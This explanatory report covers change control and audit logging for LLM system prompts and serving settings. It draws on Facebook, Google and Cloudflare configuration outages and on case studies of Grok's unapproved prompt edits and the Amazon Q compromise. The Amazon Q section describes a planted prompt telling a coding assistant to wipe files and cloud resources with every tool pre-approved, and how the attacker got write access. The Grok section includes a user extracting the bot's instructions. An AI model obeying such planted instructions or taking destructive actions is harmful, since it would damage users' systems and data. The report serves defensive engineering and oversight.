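# Change management and tamper-evident logging for deployed prompts and serving configuration

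## What shapes a deployed model besides its weights

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, using numbers called weights, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training. A company that offers such a model to the public runs the weights inside a larger service, whose settings are called the serving configuration. It consists of written instructions that precede every conversation, filters that can block a request, numbers that control how random the answers are, and a list of actions the model may take. Editing any of these can change how the model answers every user without changing the weights.

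Change management is the set of rules and systems that determine who may alter a live service, what checks must come first, and what record is kept. Software companies have long applied it to code, but less evenly to serving configuration. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" after someone bypassed the company's review process and edited its instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI, Elon Musk's company, promised new checks on its own employees. Locks and passwords keep strangers out, but the person making the edit often works for the company and needs access to do the job. It therefore matters what each control proves, and what it leaves open, when the editor is an insider.

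Settings alone can change what a deployed model does. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that divert requests about cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. In the company's own tests, which included no attempts to evade the filters, Fable 5 with its filters set to block made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. In the more than 95% of sessions where no filter triggered, the two products performed about the same. Anyone able to switch off Fable 5's filters could therefore turn it into something close to Mythos 5 without changing the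 weights.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant to find a train to Lyon on Friday. Most large services handle the request with some version of each step below, though the order varies between services and some steps run at the same time.

The service first picks a model, a step called routing that the user may never notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user hit the usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the rule for choosing a model also changed over time.

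Next the service places the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator (the company running the application), before the user's text in every conversation. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, operators often use it to define the model's "tone, rules, or operational context". These instructions can be long and specific. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared Anthropic's published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a large new section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics, another forbidding it to draw known characters, and a request to avoid the word "genuinely". He also found that Anthropic had changed the prompt of an older model, Opus 4, twice without giving the model a new version number. A user who knows only the model's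 name therefore doesn't know which instructions it is running under.

The published text is not the whole prompt either. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned, the model output rules for the tool and an explanation that they came from extra blocks the service adds depending on which features are on. A model's description of its own input is weak evidence, though the rules must have come from somewhere. The same model can also run under different instructions in different places. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically updates the prompts in its apps, and that these updates do not apply to developers who use the model through its programming interface (API).

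The model needs tools to look up trains, and its tool permissions list the actions it may take, such as searching the web, running commands or sending email. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show how finely an operator can now set these permissions. For agents that Anthropic hosts, a policy can leave each tool call to the server, which runs it, denies it or pauses for a person's approval. Since October 2026, a customer's administrator has also been able to turn off web fetching for a whole organisation from one settings page. Any request that includes the web fetch tool then fails with an error, whichever team wrote the application.

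A safety classifier may screen a request before the main model answers. It is a separate model that examines inputs or outputs and can block them. On Fable 5, a flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the service informed the user of the switch. Screening can also use the main model's own processing of the text. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that, for Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes on anything it flags. Business customers can add their own check, in which Anthropic holds each prompt until the customer's security server allows or denies it. How the service handles a failure of that check is also configurable, so someone other than the person who chose the setting could change it.

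Reasoning effort controls how much work the model does before and during its answer. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max. The default matters because most people never change it. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium to stop the interface from appearing to freeze. Although the weights had not changed, users complained about quality for six weeks, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) traces the complaints to this change and two others.

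Sampling settings control how the service picks each next token, a token being a word or fragment of a word. At every step the model gives each candidate token a score, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, with the temperature T dividing every score first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The least likely token's chance falls from one in 11 to one in 63. Unlikely tokens are chosen more often as the temperature rises, which makes answers less predictable.

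A related setting, top_p, excludes the least probable tokens. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, the service ranks the candidates from most to least probable and keeps them until their combined probability reaches the chosen value. With top_p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the first two tokens in the example have a combined probability of 0.91, so the third can never appear.

Operators have lost some of these controls. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature or top_p, according to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many vendors' models. Anthropic also removed the sampling settings from its main Python library in August 2026. Where the settings remain available, they can affect safeguards as well as style. Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's watermark, a hidden marker of AI-written text, if the request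 changes the temperature.

Screening may continue while the model is responding. An output classifier checks the model's text as well as the user's and can stop the answer partway. Anthropic's billing rules distinguish refusals before any output from refusals mid-stream, which implies that the service can halt an answer it has begun.

### Where the settings live

These settings are usually spread across several systems. A setting may be a line in the source repository, the shared store of files from which engineers build the software, or a value in a configuration store, a central service from which running programs read their current settings. A feature flag is a switch in such a store that turns something on for chosen users. Other settings are in a vendor console, a website where customers of the model's supplier enter settings through forms, or in an ordinary database next to customer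 records.

The consulting firm McKinsey kept the system prompts of its internal assistant, Lilli, in a database. In February 2026 an automated agent from the security firm CodeWall broke into the database and reportedly found 95 system prompts, all writable. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) points out that an attacker could have changed the assistant's advice across the firm without changing any code. McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it within hours, but its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) concerns client data and does not mention prompts.

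The table gives common arrangements. Companies differ, and one service may use several at once.

| Setting | Who usually controls it | Where it may live |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The model's supplier | A trained router, with usage limits in a configuration store |
| System prompt | The operator of the application | Source repository, vendor console or database row |
| Tool permissions | The operator, within limits the supplier sets | The application's code, an agent's definition, or a console page |
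| Safety classifiers | Mostly the supplier | The supplier's own systems; customers may add a check |
| Effort and sampling | The operator, or the supplier's default | The application's code, a configuration store or a feature flag |

Scattered configuration records matter most when something goes wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators would need to know which model version, prompt template, sampling settings and feature flags were live that day, and who had approved them. According to the paper, in many current deployments that information is spread across experiment trackers, test logs, configuration files and email threads. The paper does not count how many companies have this problem.

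### From author to live service

A code change usually goes through a fixed series of steps. The author edits a private copy of the files and saves the result in version control, software that stores every past state of a file with its author, time and differences. The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared copy. A colleague reviews the differences line by line while a server runs automated tests. An approval gate is a technical check that stops the change from going live until the named reviewer has approved it and the tests have passed. Many companies add separation of duties, the rule that no single person can write, approve and release the same change. After approval, engineers use a staged rollout, in which the new version receives a small share of traffic first and more if nothing breaks. If something does break, they restore the previous version,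 which is called a rollback.

Developers can also edit prompts in a vendor's console. OpenAI used to let them store prompts on its platform, a feature it announced in *Enhanced Prompt Management*. Each stored prompt combined messages, tool definitions and model settings, and had saved versions. On its help site, OpenAI instructed authors to draft the text, optionally attach an evaluation (a set of test cases with graded answers), and publish. It advised them to rerun the evaluation by hand after each publication until automatic runs became available.

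That process kept the version history, so customers could return to an earlier version of a prompt. But it didn't require a second person to review a change before publication. Testing was optional, and the guidance was to repeat the test after release, when users might already be receiving the new answers. Staged rollout was also left to the customer. An application could specify a numbered version of the prompt in its code, so that switching to a new version also required a code change, but OpenAI's own launch example omitted the number.

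OpenAI has since scheduled these prompt objects to shut down on 30 November 2026. *Migrate from prompt objects* advises customers to move the text into source code, where changes go through pull requests and can be tested before release. OpenAI's guide *Prompting* likewise advises developers to "treat prompts as application code." This is a vendor's recommendation, and OpenAI gives no data on how many errors the extra steps catch.

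Moving a setting into the repository helps only if the repository is the sole way to change it. Since September 2026, Anthropic's command-line tool has been able to create and update hosted agents from files in a customer's repository after someone approves the plan it prints, and the approver can be the person who wrote the change. Anthropic's API also accepts updates to an agent directly. Both routes are write paths, a term for any way to change a live setting, whether or not it goes through the approval gate. Some companies deliberately keep an emergency path, a faster write path that lets urgent changes skip some checks and be reviewed afterwards. Settings often have more write paths than code does, partly for technical reasons and partly out of habit.

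### Keeping a record

Version control shows what a file contained, while an audit log records who changed what, when, and with whose approval. The log can also cover changes that never passed through a file, such as a setting switched in a console. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers recorded in the same sequence as the technical events, so that an investigator can see whether permission came before or after the release.

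A log is useful against an insider only if the insider cannot rewrite it unnoticed. A tamper-proof log would be one that nobody could alter, which is hard to guarantee when administrators control the machines that store it. A tamper-evident log might still be altered, but changes to old entries, or their removal, can be detected. Software can do this with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if any part of the data changes. Someone still has to check the log against hashes known to be from the original entries. A log may also be append-only, meaning that the software accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits or deletions of old ones, though a person who controls the software may be able to lift that restriction.

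### Three kinds of failure

An unauthorised edit is a change that goes live without the approval the company's own rules require. According to xAI, the Grok edit was one. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that the company dated the edit to the early hours of 14 May and restored the earlier prompt. The remedy is an approval gate on every write path and monitoring that detects when the live setting differs from the approved one. Better testing of proposed changes would not have helped, because the edit bypassed the process that includes testing.

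An authorised edit can also do harm. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make its answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model worse at programming, and the company withdrew it four days later. An approval gate does not stop a harmful edit that reviewers see no reason to reject. Testing that resembles real use, a staged rollout and a quick rollback help, but the tests are hard to get right. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems that users were reporting that spring.

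Someone may falsify the change record even while the model behaves normally. For example, an employee could make an unapproved edit, restore the old prompt an hour later, and then delete both log entries or add a backdated approval. Reviewers and tests would not catch this because they check proposed changes, not the history of past ones. A tamper-evident log can expose the deletion if someone outside the employee's control holds a copy or fingerprint of the earlier log, but it cannot expose an edit that was never logged. People outside a company face the same problem when they read its explanation of an incident. The public knows that the Grok edit was unauthorised because xAI said so, and a company embarrassed by a properly approved change would have some reason to say the same.

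## Why these settings have been easier to change than code

Web companies were changing the settings of live services long before they ran chatbots, and several have published figures and incident reports about these changes. AI laboratories have published much less about their own systems. Most of the evidence on why changes to settings bypass the controls that companies apply to code therefore comes from social networks and cloud providers, and not all of it applies to prompts.

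### Changes without a build

A change to code usually needs a build, which turns the source files into a program that servers can run. Engineers then copy the program to the servers and restart it. A setting in a configuration store can change without any of these steps, because running programs monitor the store and load new values as they appear. Engineers call this live reload.

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes how the company now called Meta delivered changes to settings. Engineers saved settings in a version-control repository. A program watched the repository and passed each change to a distribution service, which pushed it through a tree of machines to a small helper program on every server. Saving the change took about 5 seconds, picking it up another 5, and reaching hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents about 4.5 more.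 Delivery has since become faster. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a podcast interview, the engineer Joe Romano says changes regularly reach the whole fleet in five seconds or less.

That speed makes settings valuable in an emergency. Romano describes a faulty settings change at Instagram that had reached four regions and was causing errors that users could see. Engineers reversed it within seconds. If the fault had been in a new version of the Instagram server, they would have had to release the server again in all four regions. Some settings also control code that many services share, and no single team can roll that code back everywhere by restarting its own service.

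Live settings also make experiments easier to run. Facebook's engineers commonly released unfinished features disabled, then used a tool called Gatekeeper to turn them on for 1% of employees, then 10%, then all employees, then 5% of users in one region, and finally everyone. Each step was an edit to a live setting. In 2014, engineers created or updated tens of thousands of Gatekeeper projects. Few of those experiments would have been practical if each step had needed a software release.

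The engineers' accounts give good support for both causes, emergency use and experiments. Both were deliberate, because companies built these systems to let people change a service quickly. The other causes have more to do with checks that nobody built.

### Facebook's checks and the errors that passed them

By 2015 Facebook's engineers were making thousands of configuration changes a day, and any engineer could make one. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites the Facebook paper as finding that configuration changes were more frequent than code changes and that 49.5% of configuration changes were two-line revisions. According to *Facebook Configuration Management*, a summary of the same paper by Continuous Delivery 2.0, the company at first reviewed only some configuration changes and tested them by hand, but later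 made review mandatory and automated much of the testing.

The mature system had four checks. It first ran validators, short programs that developers wrote to check that a setting obeyed stated rules. A colleague then reviewed the change as if it were code. If the change affected the public website, automated tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the service. The last check was a canary test, which applied the new setting to some of the live servers, typically 20 at first and then a cluster of thousands, and compared them with the rest. A change could fail this test if, for example, people using the new setting clicked on links noticeably less often than people using the old one. The canary test took about ten minutes, roughly 40 times as long as the delivery that followed.

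Configuration was still involved in 16% of Facebook's high-impact incidents over three months, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*. Some were plain mistakes such as typos, some appeared only under heavy load, and others came from correct settings that exposed faults in the code. Sun and colleagues, who had analysed hundreds of such incidents, found that trivial mistakes rarely cause them, which they credit to review and validation. More often, a valid new value activates code that nobody has exercised or breaks an unwritten rule. In one of their examples, an administrator of Hadoop, a data-processing system, switches an authorisation setting from false to true. Both values are legal and the change appears to improve security, so a reviewer who reads only the changed line has no reason to object, but the new value makes the program run code with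 an unknown bug.

In another Facebook incident, the canary test caught the problem, but the engineer released the change anyway, causing crashes. Because the engineer could overrule the test, it did not work as an approval gate. Romano describes the same temptation to dismiss a failed test a decade later. Meta's health signals are noisy, so an engineer whose change fails a test may assume the failure was random and try again. Meta now compares the repeated attempts and automatically warns the engineer to stop if the same damage appears each time. This helps when an engineer is overconfident, but it would do less to stop someone who knows the change is harmful, unless the system also blocks the release.

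Configuration edits outnumbered code edits but accounted for only 16% of serious incidents, so the figure does not show that a configuration edit was more dangerous than a code edit, and each one may well have been safer. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) considers whether the bad reputation of configuration changes is an illusion, produced by how common they are or by which incident reports people remember, but takes the view that the effect is real. Facebook's numbers cannot settle the question, because they don't give incidents per change for code and configuration separately. They do show how many opportunities for error there were, and how little time anyone had to intervene once a change had passed its tests.

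A review of the paper, also titled *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), asks how canary tests would catch a slow fault such as a memory leak, or harm to a service outside the test's monitoring. This limit matters more for language models than it did for Facebook, because a server crash shows up on a graph within minutes, while a prompt edit that makes medical answers slightly less careful might not show up on any graph.

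### Three outages at two companies

Google and Cloudflare both had staged rollouts for code in 2025. Both suffered large outages when a change took another route.

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud failed in many regions at once. According to the company's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), Google had added new checks on 29 May to Service Control, the system that applies usage limits to requests. Google released the new code region by region without trouble, but this rollout didn't test the checks because no policy yet existed that would make them run. On 12 June someone inserted a policy change containing blank fields, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in one region after another when the new code tried to read the blank fields.

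In its report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced on a status page, Google blames the outage on missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag. With a flag, the company could have enabled the new checks gradually, starting with internal projects, and would have caught the fault in staging, a pre-release test environment. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google promised to communicate better about such incidents in future.

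Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. According to its incident report (Cloudflare, 2025), a machine-learning model scores each request for signs that a bot sent it, using a file that lists the traits to examine. A database query regenerated this file every five minutes and the company sent it to every server, because attackers change their methods quickly. That morning engineers altered database permissions, and the query began returning duplicate rows. The file outgrew a fixed limit of 200 traits, and the software that read it failed. Because the engineers were updating the database gradually, good and bad files alternated for a while, and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff first suspected an attack. It took about three hours to restore most traffic.

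Nobody had edited the harmful file by hand. The permissions change was being rolled out gradually, but the resulting file was not.

The second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December, began while the company was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so engineers turned it off through a global configuration system that had no gradual rollout. They followed the written procedure for an established emergency switch, but nobody had ever applied that switch to this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Requests failed for about 25 minutes for customers representing about 28% of the company's web traffic. The inspection change, which could plausibly have harmed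 customers, had gone out slowly without causing an outage, but the tool change seemed irrelevant to them and went everywhere in seconds.

Cloudflare had already promised reforms after November but had not finished them. InfoQ (2026) reported on the resulting plan, Code Orange: Fail Small, under which settings would go through the same stages as software. Cloudflare completed the work in spring 2026. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change and releases it in stages, with automatic rollback. Servers that receive a file they cannot read now keep using the last good one. The company says that in most cases its configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. It also widened emergency access, because its engineers had depended on tools that could fail along with the network. More than 200 staff rehearsed the procedure in April.

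### Why settings had weaker checks

The outages support the idea that companies treat settings as data that a program reads, and reserve their strictest checks for the program itself. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) ranks data changes as the most frightening, followed by configuration changes and then code changes. An earlier Surfing Complexity post suggests that release systems support configuration less well than code. It cites Salesforce, which had automated staged releases for many of its systems but handled its DNS (the internet's address directory) differently.

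Settings have been changed with fewer safeguards than code partly because of the effort those safeguards required. Before Snapstone, Cloudflare's teams could already release settings gradually, but the safe route was not the default, as it was for code. Each team had to do considerable work to arrange it, and the practice was uneven. If this explanation is right, giving prompts the same default route as code will achieve more than reminding engineers to be careful with them.

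The lack of a compiler is another plausible cause, though the evidence is mixed. A compiler translates source code into a runnable program and rejects some errors as it does so. In languages with strong type systems, it also checks that each operation receives the kind of data it expects. Cloudflare wrote that such a language would have prevented the December bug, and the error did not occur in its newer software, written in Rust. But the Rust software failed in November because its code relied on the trait file always being valid. A type system can show that a program handles the kinds of data its programmers planned for, but not that the settings are sensible.

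Sun and colleagues tried to fill this gap by testing settings together with the code that uses them. An ordinary software test runs part of a program with fixed settings and checks the result. Their method replaces the fixed settings with the values engineers are about to release. In one example, a setting for the HBase database should lie between 0 and 1, but the software accepted a value of 2 and slowed down. A test caught the error by running the scheduler with the new value and checking its output. The researchers converted existing tests from five cloud systems into 7,974 such tests, which detected 96.9% of 64 real failures. The failures were already known, so the rate for new ones may be lower. The method also requires someone to have already written down what the program should do.

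Prompts lack even the basic checks. A validator can reject the number 2 for a setting that must be between 0 and 1, but English prose has no comparable range, and a language model will answer a prompt that contradicts itself. The most detailed study of prompt changes in public code gives an example in which a developer changed a prompt to request code in chunks of 150 lines but left a later sentence asking for the next 400.

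### Prompts in public repositories

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced prompt changes in Python projects on GitHub. They started with an existing collection of prompts from 20,598 projects and removed fragments shorter than 15 words. To exclude abandoned and trivial projects, they kept only those with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity, which left 1,568. Their final dataset covers changes up to August 2024 and contains 1,262 prompt changes from 243 of these projects, about five each. The study doesn't give a monthly rate, so it doesn't show whether prompts change more often than the code around them.

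Developers added text to prompts more often than they removed it, with additions making up 30% of the changes and removals 9%. They most often changed the instructions and constraints for the task, and hardly ever changed the statement of the task itself. About 60% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that touched a prompt added a feature, and 19% fixed a bug. These two shares are rough because a language model classified the commits, using a method with a reported accuracy of only 51%.

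Of 931 commit messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, and most of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Only 62, fewer than 7% of the total, gave any detail about what the developer had changed or why. These messages are a poor record for reconstructing a decision later, though the researchers did not compare them with messages about code changes. A commit that adds a feature may alter a dozen files, and its message may not mention most of them. Developers may also have explained the prompt change in a review discussion, which the researchers did not examine.

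Tests were rarer still. The researchers examined 101 projects to find ones where they could run a prompt before and after a documented change, and found suitable test cases or example inputs in seven. In four, the model's answers changed as the developer had intended. In two, they did not change, even though in one of them the developer had added worked examples to the prompt. In the last, the answers changed in a way the developer had not asked for. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt edits fail. The evidence for a shortage of tests is stronger, although some of the other 94 projects may have had tests that could not run without a private database or a user's input.

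The researchers also searched for contradictions. A language model flagged 205 changes as possibly inconsistent, and two of the researchers confirmed 15, about 1% of all the changes. In one case, the prompt called for chapters of a meaningful length, and a later edit added "Keep it short!" Most prompt edits in the sample were at least coherent, and the greater danger was that nobody knew what effect they had.

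The study covers only prompts in public source code under version control. It does not cover prompts in a vendor console or a company database, which leave no public history. Its sample consists of open-source Python projects, which differ from commercial services and even more from the internal systems of an AI laboratory. A laboratory may have extensive tests and dedicated reviewers, but it may also have private routes, unseen by outsiders, for editing prompts.

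One suggested cause, that many prompt authors are not engineers, is almost untested in this sample. Vendor consoles let a product manager or a lawyer edit a prompt, but the GitHub study covers only prompts written by developers, and Facebook's figures describe a company where engineers made the changes. Apart from engineers, the only authors that appear clearly in the records are programs. At Facebook, automation submitted 39% of configuration changes, and at Cloudflare a scheduled query produced the file that took down the network. An approval rule written for human authors may miss changes made by programs.

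### Can edits be fast and still reviewed?

The best argument for keeping edits fast is that delay also does harm. If a live model is misbehaving, a prompt edit may be the quickest remedy, as when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt overnight in April 2025 to reduce its flattery while it prepared to restore an earlier model. Security teams also need to respond quickly to attackers. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a post by a Meta engineer, points out that a company could prevent every configuration incident by banning configuration changes, but then it couldn't use them to fix anything. Slow procedures can also weaken safety checks. The engineer's team found that too much friction could lead people to use its automatic canary tests less. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* warns that mistakes become more likely when people have no easy way to update a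 setting.

Facebook's timings are a partial answer. Its tests added ten minutes to a delivery that took about 15 seconds, but the company still made thousands of changes a day with mandatory review. Cloudflare made gradual release the default after two outages caused by changes that were released without it. At Meta, according to the engineer Ishwari Aghav, a short canary release now takes about 30 minutes and a longer progressive one a couple of hours on average. Prompt edits are rarely urgent, so most can wait that long.

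Adding checks has a cost that grows faster than one might expect. Every automated test sometimes fails a safe change by chance. If a change must pass n tests, and a safe change passes test i with probability pᵢ, and the tests fail independently, then the chance that it passes them all is the product:

P(pass) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The @Scale post gives a hypothetical case in which three tests together pass a safe change 86% of the time. Adding three more lowers the pass rate to 23%, mostly because of one unreliable test, and removing that test raises the rate to 76%. To find unreliable tests, Meta repeatedly runs each one on a change to a setting that no program reads. Such a change cannot break anything, so every failure is a false alarm. Meta skips tests that fail too often, and the post reports only one large incident that a skipped test might have caught. By then the automatic tests covered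 more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident.

That trick would not work for a prompt without changes. A test of a language model has to score answers that vary between runs, and an unread setting would reveal that variation but not whether the test measures the right thing.

The volume of changes is also rising. Aghav reports that AI tools have driven a multifold increase at Meta. Romano points out that the expected number of incidents is the number of changes multiplied by the chance that each one causes an incident, so if changes triple, that chance must fall to a third to keep the total the same. Meta is therefore considering whether to put all new code behind settings, which engineers can reverse faster than a release. This would speed up recovery and put more of the company's behaviour under the control of settings.

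The conflict is smaller when the urgent change is a rollback. Instagram's engineers reversed a recent edit, and Cloudflare ended its November outage by restoring an older file, so reviewers had nothing new to judge in either case. The December switch came from an emergency tool, but it put the network into a state that nobody had tried. An overnight prompt edit is closer to the December case, because new wording can have effects that its author did not foresee.

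These companies built their systems to catch mistakes by people who wanted the service to work. According to Romano, Meta blames its systems in incident reviews rather than the person who made the change, which is sensible when the person is honest. The companies' automatic tests check for crashes, errors and lost revenue. If an employee quietly changed a chatbot's instructions on one political subject, the edit might cause none of these and could pass every stage of a rollout.

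## Case reports of unapproved prompt edits

At least three times in 2025, someone changed the instructions of a live AI product without the approval its owner expected. Two of the edits were to Grok's prompt, in February and May, and xAI attributed both to people inside the company. In July, an outsider misused an access token to insert a destructive prompt into Amazon's programming assistant. Most of the evidence comes from what the two companies chose to disclose, users' screenshots and, in Amazon's case, the public history of a source repository.

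### February 2025: sources on Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on the evening of 17 February 2025. Within days, a user of Musk's social network X asked it who spread the most disinformation there, and asked it to "print out all instructions" it was following. The list it produced, according to eWeek, included a rule to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* traces the screenshots to a user known as Wyatt Walls. The screenshots alone would have been weak evidence, but Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who ran xAI's engineering, confirmed that the rule was real.

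Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had no part in it. In the posts that reporters quoted, he did not explain which system the employee used or whether any rule required a second person's approval. Whether or not such a rule existed, one person could add a politically loaded instruction to the product alone. An employee more familiar with the company's culture might have chosen not to, but Babuschkin's account describes no control that would have prevented the edit.

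He also wrote that xAI reverted the prompt "immediately" once people pointed it out, but xAI did not say when the edit was made. Grok 3 had launched on 17 February, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported the reversal on 23 February, so the rule was live in Grok 3 for at most six days.

Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", because xAI let users see Grok's prompt. He had a point, since users would otherwise have had only Grok's oddly selective answers to go on. But users discovered the edit only after it was live, and only because somebody happened to ask the right question. Part of the record also disappeared when someone later deleted a post in which Babuschkin defended open prompts. Willison could quote it in July only because another user had kept a screenshot.

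Removing the rule did not fully restore the old answers. The Decoder reports that Grok stayed more guarded about Musk and Trump, and that in April tests it still no longer named them as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. Ordinary retraining or different search results could also explain the shift. When someone asked xAI to be open about those other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Rolling back a prompt restores only the prompt, and users had no way to check the other settings.

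### May 2025: "white genocide"

According to xAI, the second edit went live at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, changed the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X, and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa, into answers about baseball salaries and streaming services. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it again brought up "white genocide". An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) quotes her as reasoning that someone must have hard-coded the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

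According to The Decoder, *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, and other outlets soon reproduced it. It stopped within a few hours and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Associated Press also dates the fix to Wednesday, so the edit lasted less than a day, though xAI never gave the time of the reversal. The company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing its explanation late on Thursday.

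In that explanation, which VentureBeat reproduces in full, xAI said the edit "circumvented" an existing code review process for prompt changes. So by May xAI had a review process, but there was also a way to bypass it. An administrator may have overridden the gate, someone may have written directly to the store from which the live bot read its prompt, or a colleague may have approved the change without reading it. Each would need a different repair, and xAI did not reveal which one happened. It also did not publish the text of the edit or name the editor, and Engadget notes that it did not say what happened to the people involved. xAI implied that an employee was responsible only by promising to stop employees from doing this again. Grok's replies to users attributed the edit to "some rogue employee", but those replies came after xAI's post, and the bot had no independent information about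 who had edited its prompt.

Outsiders can't tell an unapproved edit from an approved one with a bug in it. Golbeck suspected that a mistake by whoever wrote the instruction made it surface far more often than intended. Before xAI explained itself, the investor Paul Graham wrote that the replies resembled the effect of a recent software patch. Only xAI's internal approval records could show whether anyone had approved the change, and no outsider has examined them. Admitting that staff could get around its controls was unflattering for xAI, but less so than admitting that managers had approved the instruction would have been.

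The missing text made a second incident harder to explain. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the edit, since the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. But the prompt xAI published that Thursday as its normal one also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". If that line contributed, the fault lay partly in xAI's normal prompt. Only that version was public, so nobody outside xAI could compare the two.

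### July 2025: a wiping prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a programming assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Many people use it through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, and AWS keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository. Unlike the Grok edits, this change came from an outsider, who had obtained an access token, which works as a password for programs.

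AWS (2025) explains how such a token could leak from CodeBuild, its service that automatically builds and tests proposed changes, including some from strangers. A stranger could submit a pull request whose code, when run during the build, copied the build machine's memory and extracted the token. The Q extension's token had more permissions than it should have, including write access to the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the attacker used it to commit malicious code, which the release process then included automatically. Because the token was valid, GitHub treated the commit as coming from an authorized account.

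Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* recovers the sequence of events from public GitHub records. On Sunday 13 July at 20:10 UTC, the attacker saved the malicious prompt in a backup file. A second commit twenty minutes later changed the script that packages the extension so that it fetched the backup file and substituted it for a normal source file. The substitution happened only in production builds, so that tests would not run against it. The commit message duplicated one that another contributor had written for a different change, so the commit would have looked like a routine fix to anyone skimming the history.

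404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the prompt told the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources. The command that launched the assistant also approved every tool in advance and turned off questions to the user. Because the edit loosened tool permissions as well as adding the instruction, a review of only the prompt's wording would have missed the permission changes.

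AWS released the altered extension as version 1.84.0 on 17 July at 20:29 UTC. The following evening, AWS removed the packaging change in a pull request with three reviewers, more than usual for that repository, according to Zenity. AWS released the clean version, 1.85.0, at 03:58 UTC on 19 July, about 31.5 hours after the altered one. By then the malicious code had been in the main branch, from which AWS builds releases, for just over five days.

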